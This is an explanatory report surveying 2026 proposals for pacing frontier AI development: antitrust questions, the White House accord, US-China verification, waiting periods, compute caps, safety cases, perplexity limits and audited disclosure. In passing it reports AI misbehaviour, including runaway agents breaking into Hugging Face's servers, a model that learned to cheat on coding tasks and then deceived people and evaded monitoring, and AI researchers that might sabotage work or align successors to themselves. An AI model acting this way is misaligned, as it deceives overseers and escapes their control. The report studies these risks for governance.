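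The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the day after that, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, but they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

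Public approval is weak evidence of an agreement. When Musk wrote "Dario is right", he didn't commit his company to anything, and Hassabis said the details still needed working out. The weeks of private work could matter more if the companies discussed how fast to train rather than security methods.

If a court did find an agreement, a sincere concern about safety might not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry that wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one.

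Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For example, courts often allow competitors to set technical standards together, and the Justice Department can tell companies by letter whether it would challenge a plan, though the letter doesn't prevent private lawsuits. By November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was asking lawyers whether an agreed slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

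An antitrust exemption for AI companies has some support in Congress, where senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration has been hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration has also called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the exemption companies sought as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

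A law that set the pace would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying the government and wouldn't need to make a deal with each other. It would also help with mistrust between AI companies, which keep their best models secret and so can't easily tell whether a rival is keeping its word. OpenAI's framework already lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

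### The White House accord

The US government's response so far has been a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document calling for four layers of checks on the companies' work, including assessment by outsiders and independent supervision at board level. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

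The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) stresses in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it refers only vaguely to future laws. Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Amodei's description seems fairer. If companies do admit outside evaluators, those evaluators could check whether they keep a later agreement on pace. But a company that expects to gain by breaking a promise needs more than a moral reason to keep it. In the two-team example, the accord might let the leading team discover that its rival was cheating, but it wouldn't make the rival stop.

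### The view from Beijing

Amodei's September essay asked companies to slow down and the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, collected similar reactions from researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecoms and technology, objected that Amodei admits a slowdown will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

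The newspaper was just as critical of Americans who opposed a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who thought both American camps wanted to contain China. Others wanted the two countries to cooperate, arguing that winning the race wouldn't protect anyone from the risks, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

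State media choose which experts to quote, so these articles are better evidence of what the government wants people to hear than of what Chinese researchers think. But the complaint isn't only propaganda. The German technology site The Decoder called an earlier Amodei essay, from June, "Cold War logic in AI clothing". On 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy rather than hold it back.

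The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. By mid-September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that after Xi visited Washington later that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his second essay. It could be useful if runaway agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into the other country's systems, because its government might otherwise assume that the attack was deliberate.

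Shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen in November, Liu and Widder wrote that observers expected the two leaders to continue the dialogue. But a dialogue and a reporting channel don't limit anyone's AI training.

### Checking what another country does

A limit would need verification, which is harder between states than between companies in one country because no court can order a foreign government to open its data centres. Chips are the easiest thing to check, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and inspectors can count the chips inside. But the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, so inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, and finding out may expose commercial or military secrets. As training methods improve, inspectors would also have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

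Arms control has both succeeded and failed. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases and keep watch outside a missile factory. The two sides still did not trust each other much, but they could count missiles, which is easier than identifying training runs.

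### Three strategies

Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate first, with government help where competition law hinders this. Under his proposal, the United States would seek a safety agreement with China but keep its export controls in the meantime. Chhabra (2025) testified in the Senate that Anthropic concentrates on chips because it sees access to them, and to the tools for making them, as the most important factor under US control that might let China close the gap.

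In the race model, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, so a larger gap lets the leader be more careful. Export controls could widen the gap, but they could also increase the enmity. In the two-team example, the gap was 0.3 and the enmity 0.5, so the safety level was 0.6. If export controls raised the gap to 0.4 and the enmity to 0.8, the safety level would fall to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the reaction in Beijing doesn't show how large the real effect would be. But if a country restricts its rival's chips to gain time for safety and then doesn't use the time that way, it has increased the enmity without becoming any safer.

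The Toda Peace Institute, which studies conflict, also objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, rules covering only a group of democracies can't contain them. The institute would give a body with wider legitimacy, working alongside the United Nations, the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

The AI Futures Project would pause first and negotiate during the pause. Lifland thinks an early pause would show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed, American companies would go only as fast as they had to to avoid losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down. A pause gives China more reason to believe American warnings than a speech would, but it also gives China a reason to negotiate slowly, since every month of talks would shrink the American lead.

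*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a mutual one and be ready to threaten trade restrictions if China refuses. The claim that China would reject a one-sided deal is consistent with the race model, in which a rival that gains nothing from the leader's success has no reason to agree. The trade threat might backfire, because a country that fears losing access to foreign technology has more reason to build its own.

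Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that goes much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and would monitor runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility. The treaty would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to verify, though people could keep using today's AI.

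The draft concedes that under the treaty the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It also concedes that inspections might leak sensitive information and that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though it considers this risk smaller than on the current path. It acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. The draft accepts these drawbacks because it considers racing to superintelligence more dangerous.

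Much of the disagreement is about which outcome is worse. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which corresponds to high enmity in the race model. The treaty is based on the expectation that superintelligence built in a race would be disastrous whoever builds it, so being first is worth little. The strategies also differ in how long they assume safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, democracies might manage much of it alone, especially if they slow down rather than stop, but no strategy works without China if the work takes many years.

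All of these strategies, though, start with finding ways to check what a developer is doing with its chips. The United States could begin testing those methods on its own companies without waiting for a treaty. It could also begin a modest slowdown now, within the months its lead allows, and see how China responds. Both sides of the argument currently have to guess at that response, so the result would give negotiators evidence.

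### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

Many critics suspect that the companies asking for a slowdown want to protect their own position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and that the company was preparing to go public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Critics can also cite Amodei himself, who wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

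Whether a slowdown protects the leading company depends on the rule. A limit on how fast every company may improve its models keeps the leader in front, but if every company must stop at a certain level of ability, the followers catch up and the leader loses the most. Expensive safety requirements favour large companies over small ones, unless they apply only to models that small companies couldn't afford to train. A private agreement between the leading companies is the easiest arrangement to abuse, because the people who would profit from it also write the terms.

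The accusation about share prices is weaker. Even if investors take warnings as a sign of technical leadership, slower progress would normally reduce revenue, and Anthropic will want investors to expect high revenue. Basu reports that the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is weak evidence of the company's motives, since companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

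Anthropic's delayed training run is some evidence of sincerity, because the company accepted the delay without any promise that its rivals would do the same. The evidence isn't very strong, because Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Much stronger evidence would be a company's support for a binding limit set by someone else, at a level that allowed its rivals to catch up.

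The companies' motives also don't affect whether the danger is real. Hugging Face knew that agents had broken into its servers without relying on Amodei's word, and AISI tested the Astra models itself. Motives matter more for deciding who should write and enforce the rules. If Congress allows companies to coordinate, it could limit the exemption to safety, require a government official to attend the meetings and publish what the companies agree. Those conditions would make it much harder for companies to divide up the market, but would do little to hinder those that only want time for safety work.

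## Proposed ways to set the pace of development

The plan that the heads of four leading labs endorsed in September 2026 contained no figures. Since the summer, researchers and the companies have suggested four main kinds of rule: a waiting period before a new model can work on its successors, a limit on the computing power a company can spend on capabilities research, a requirement that a company make a safety case before going ahead, and an agreement among all companies not to exceed a certain level of capability.

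In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that someone needs to work out the details of pacing soon. Leicht expects American politicians to want slower progress before long, and thinks that without a well-designed rule they will choose a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or banning new models. Leicht also separates pacing from safety regulation, because slower progress gives security teams and legislators more time to react even if the law sets no safety standard.

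### Amodei's five principles

The fullest outline of a law so far is the one in Amodei's November essay. Amodei lists five elements that he thinks any effective legislation needs:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
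3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside assessors roughly an employee's access.
4. **A speed limit.** A new model would have to wait before helping to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that reached certain levels of ability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would also let the government block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this but doubts that any procedure could avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too weak.

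Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, but adds that liability alone doesn't give companies strong enough incentives.

### A waiting period for new models

The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. A company would initially have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

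Researchers keep working during the wait, but with an older model. Suppose each new model takes 12 months of research at today's speed, and each one doubles the speed of research. The table shows what a two-month wait would do.

| Model | Arrives with no wait (month) | Arrives with a two-month wait (month) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Second | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| Third | 21 | 23 | 2 |
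| Fourth | 22.5 | 25.5 | 3 |

Each wait delays progress by only half its length, because the older model is still half as useful as the newer one. The delays add up, so later models are delayed more than earlier ones. Six waits of 14 days would therefore delay progress by about 42 days, half of the 84 that Häggström calculated by assuming no progress during a wait.

Lifland's estimates follow a similar pattern. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

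An auditor checking a waiting period would need to know which model each research job used. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that a company could also cheat by doing the research with the public version of its new model or with a rival's new model. The auditor would therefore have to look at more than the company's internal jobs.

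The main objection is that the wait is too short. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested letting companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A long lag would slow research and also delay the point at which the AI doing the research could sabotage it or align the next model to itself instead of to people. Amodei can reply that his figure is only a starting point, and Lifland agrees that even Anthropic's 14 days is useful practice. But Häggström objects that Amodei recommends the longer wait for everyone and won't have Anthropic adopt it alone.

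The law's wording could matter as much as the length of the wait. A company might improve its model in many small steps and argue that none of them made it "significantly" more capable. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every step, so a law with a looser definition would gain less time than estimated.

### A cap on research computing power

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit how much computing power goes into capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping that research at 15% of a company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

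They count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That includes experiments, preparing training data, training itself and running the AI agents that help with all three. The table shows their example of a company before and after a reallocation. The example stops at about 20% rather than 15%, and the figures don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
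|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers and safety research would each get well over twice as much computing power. The company might earn more for a while, since it could sell much of the computing power it had used for research. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has already suggested that Meta might shift computing power from research to running models.

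In this example, capabilities research keeps about 30% of its former computing power. By Tadepalli's formula, that would slow research to about 58% of its old speed if the labour stayed the same. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips. If they did all the work and the company had to cut their labour in proportion, research would slow to 30% of its old speed. A cap therefore slows research more when a company relies more on AI to do it.

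A cap on the share of computing power used for AI research weakens as the total grows. A company that cut that share from 64% to 15% would be back to its old amount of research computing power once its total had grown 4.3-fold. If the total quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, that takes just over a year. One answer is to cap the amount instead of the share. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting AI research to 10% of the computing power a company has at the end of 2026, or even to nothing, as a stopgap.

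Some discoveries need little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models and doubted that caps on computing power would be enough on their own. However, among the improvements that took significant resources, the computing power required doubled each year, which suggests that a fixed cap would rule out more of them over time.

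Leicht objects that companies could easily game limits on inputs, most obviously by labeling capabilities work as safety work. Lifland and colleagues addressed this in their August proposal, which would have reserved at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counted as safety, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, and few would hide a valuable discovery in work their competitors could read.

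Gan instead asks why the computing power for safety should come from capabilities research at all. In Gan's main scenario, taking it from customers reduces the chance of catastrophe to within one percentage point of the chance under the best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research. The AI Futures Project wants the opposite transfer because it doubts that safety research can finish in time without a delay. If it is right, a rule that does not delay any capability won't be enough.

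A California bill introduced in December 2026 would combine a cap with a waiting period from April 2027. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The wait would restart whenever a company changed a model's weights, so the company could not avoid the rule through many small improvements. During the wait, the company could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

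### A required safety case

Under a safety-case rule, a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. OpenAI's September guidelines for its own training runs are a version of this without the outside auditors.

Nobody can say how much delay such a rule would cause. It could range from none, if every company makes a convincing safety case on time, to a complete halt in development if no company can. This variability is an advantage if auditors can tell safe models from dangerous ones, because the rule would then delay only the dangerous ones.

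Westover doubts that auditors can reliably judge whether a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgement calls on complicated questions, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, which would leave the public worse informed than if nobody had reviewed the models. Regulators might also favour some companies over others, since they would have no clear standard to follow.

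The other half of Westover's critique would apply even if auditors never made a mistake. Westover compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. By the time the rule slows a company down, the company may have discovered how to build a dangerous model, and somebody could steal the method. Other countries would also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows it is serious. A rule that only blocks dangerous uses might also discourage companies from releasing or testing their models, so the public would know less about what the models can do.

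Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who led the work on *Sleeper Agents*, defends blocking as a way to set the pace. He would block internal deployment, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments, rather than move computing power away from research. This answers some of Westover's criticism, because it would stop a dangerous model from helping build its successor.

Lifland and Romeo Dean replied to Hubinger on LessWrong in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). They compare a compute cap with two simple rules against internal deployment: a lag, like Amodei's waiting period, and a freeze, which bans models above a fixed level of ability from AI research. They consider caps about as good or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has longer-term benefits, so they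 would ideally use both. If one turned out to be much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

The two sides are closer than they seem. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors, would probably be the ideal system if it could be carried out well. Under such a limit, a company might choose a safer AI design that was ten times less efficient, because that would let it continue development. But they object that assessors aren't ready, so safety cases make more sense as an addition to a cap or a waiting period, which would slow companies even when the assessors were wrong. Leicht reaches a similar view and would apply limits on inputs, safety standards and limits on the rate of progress in sequence.

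### Agreed ceilings on capability

OpenAI proposed the fourth kind of rule in November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

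As a measure of capability, they suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pretrained models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage of *N* tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is measured in nats. A model with an average loss of 1.8 nats has a perplexity of about 6.0, which is the uncertainty of a choice between six equally likely tokens. If further training lowers the loss to 1.6, the perplexity falls to about 5.0. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on capability has to be set as a minimum perplexity.

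*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure a week earlier. It published OpenAI's own losses, even though this helped competitors. OpenAI measures these losses on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

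Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method, reading a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable.

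Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but sees serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit, most importantly that it does not account for reinforcement learning. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese article on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index.

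| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks then deceived people and evaded monitoring in other situations. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

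In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity could slow progress by separating the effect of better pretraining from everything else in 19 open models released over 18 months. At a fixed perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 13.3 points for the leading open models overall. A cap could therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year under it would produce about six months' worth, with a 95% confidence interval of about four to nine months. The cap might slow progress less than this if companies that could improve their models only after pretraining got better at doing so. Ivanov also isn't sure that the result holds for closed frontier models.

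#### Comparing and gaming the scores

Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the published numbers directly. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300 nats. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 1.0, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.3 for both.

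Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal hidden abilities.

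Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues would welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable outsider enforced it. They expect obvious cheating to be noticed, after which developers could improve the standard. They also think a shared test for all companies would be fairly easy to build. They worry more that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter models despite the limit. A perplexity limit would therefore need other rules alongside it. Pachocki partly allows for this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

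Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also uses OpenAI's data to argue that a limit would be more useful now than in the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Those two models had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, so a limit would have restrained little. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

### Comparing the delays

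The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of several of these measures. The first three rows of the table are Lifland's median estimates, and the last is Larsen and Dean's rough estimate.

| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
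| 14-day wait | One company keeps to it throughout the period of fast progress | About 2 weeks to the same point |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15% compute cap | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The end points differ, so the rows aren't exactly comparable, but the differences in delay are much too large for that to explain them.

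In the model, as in Cotra's calculation, better AI models supply more research labour, which speeds up work on the next ones. Anthropic's pretraining delay barely affects this feedback loop, because researchers go on improving their methods and the postponed run can use whatever they find. A waiting period makes the AI labour less capable. While a compute cap lasts, it reduces both the amount of AI labour and the number of experiments.

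Several of the model's most important inputs are unknown, such as how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research. The published figures are medians from a wide range of results, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the number of months.

Results can differ widely between models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the growth rate of the length of task an AI can complete as proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving the second halves the first. If that is right, a fixed limit on research computing power would eventually bring progress almost to a halt. But the paper assumes that AI can't keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, which people who fear an intelligence explosion think it might do.

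All the estimates also assume that the rule stays in force. Each measure creates an overhang: chips that could return to research under a cap, stronger models during a waiting period, and unused training methods under a perplexity limit. As AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains, an overhang speeds up later progress only if either the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and developers can then catch up. Unused methods are the most worrying because ideas are much easier to steal than data centres. Lifland therefore wants rules that slow research itself, not only training runs.

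### Checking what companies do

All four rules need someone to check that companies follow them, but the companies have good reasons to keep outsiders away from their research. The two main proposals are embedded evaluators and audited reports on how a company uses its computing power.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but answers to another organisation. Amodei wants evaluators to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and verify that they work as the company describes. An evaluator could attend the meeting where staff decide whether a safety case is good enough, or ask an engineer why a job is using a restricted model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

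A few embedded evaluators can't watch everything in a company running many thousands of jobs. Leicht worries that if AI systems began to build new generations rapidly, even embedded evaluators might not be able to tell whether the work was safe. A company can also reduce evaluators' access at an awkward moment, as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's check on the split between capabilities and safety. A legal right of access would prevent that.

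Audited disclosure would show the evaluators where to look. For every job on its chips, the company would log who ran it, how long it ran, and which chips and model it used. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the detailed version of the plan, proposes that each report also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as other uses, so that outsiders could judge whether the classifications were right.

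The same logs would help to enforce all four rules. For a waiting period, they would show whether a research job had used a model that was too new. For a cap, they would give the share directly. If a company had failed to make a safety case or had reached a perplexity limit, the logs would show whether it had started a forbidden training run. Lifland's main argument for beginning with disclosure is that almost any rule fails if a company can break it on unmonitored chips.

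Hidden chips are therefore the most serious loophole. A company might rent computing power or disguise research as work for customers. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep records of their requests. Dean and Larsen admit that simple logging wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. A cap would then be weaker but would still cut capabilities research substantially, since the company in their example started at 64%.

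Under the proposal, the disclosures would first go in the safety framework that California already requires companies to follow, and later move into financial reports, where lying carries heavier penalties. Executives who could face those penalties would have a reason to check the figures themselves.

Companies can try this without a law. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be a convenient first test, because an evaluator would need only the date a model finished training and a log of the research jobs that used it.

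## Deciding which findings to withhold

An evaluator who can read a company's training logs will learn things the company doesn't want its rivals to know. The evaluator may then have to publish conclusions but withhold the evidence for them. AI companies face similar choices about whether to publish their own research, such as a method, a test result or a description of how a model misbehaved.

### Three reasons for secrecy

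*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be hazardous, but so can a bare idea, because a skilled group may need to know only that something is possible. Even pointing to published facts can be hazardous, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and could learn which ones worry experts.

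AI companies keep findings secret for three main reasons, and often give more than one at once. A finding may help attackers, as a working exploit for an unpatched browser would, which Bostrom calls an enemy hazard. It may speed up rivals' capabilities research, as a cheaper way to train models would. He calls this a development hazard, meaning progress that gives people dangerous abilities, whoever they are. Or the finding may be worth money, which he calls an intellectual property hazard.

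One way to separate the company's reasons for withholding a finding is to ask whom it could safely tell. It can describe a browser flaw to the browser's maker without helping criminals. It can show a training method to a regulator without speeding up any rival, as long as the regulator keeps it secret. If the company still refuses, it either distrusts the regulator's security or is protecting its income. Protecting income is reason enough for most trade secrets, but it is a poor reason to hide evidence about a danger to the public.

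A company that owns a cheaper training method has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep it secret, so it never has to work out which one it is acting on. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing a finding does more for people who would misuse it or for people who would prevent misuse. That depends on what each side would have found out anyway, how well each can use the finding, whether a good defence exists, and how widely people will adopt it.

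Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find, and most now favour disclosure. They usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a deadline, which is normally 90 days for Google's Project Zero team. This works because the maker can usually patch the flaw, and patched computers are safe from it. If attackers have already found the flaw, keeping it secret mostly helps them.

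Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed this conclusion from computer security without good reason to think it applied. If someone publishes a way to imitate any voice from a short recording, there is no manufacturer to notify. Banks have to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and millions of people have to learn to doubt a phone call that sounds like a relative. The table applies the same questions to three kinds of finding.

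| | Flaw in a program | Mutations that help bird flu spread | Cheaper way to train AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would others find it anyway? | Often, especially now that AI models search for flaws | Perhaps, but few laboratories could | Probably, since several companies work on the same problems |
| Who could misuse it? | Many criminals and governments | Skilled virologists with a suitable laboratory | Anyone with enough chips |
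| What can defenders do? | Install a patch | Watch for the mutations and prepare vaccines | Improve safeguards, with no standard fix |

Some AI findings resemble software flaws. If a researcher discovers a phrase that gets past a company's filters, the company can change the filters, so it makes sense to tell the company first and publish later. This doesn't work for models whose weights are public, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

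AI may also be weakening the case for disclosing software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview found serious vulnerabilities faster than people could patch them. A capable model can compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the flaw was, and attack computers that don't have the patch yet. A fixed 90-day disclosure deadline then makes less sense than one that depends on how quickly users install the fix.

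### The bird flu dispute

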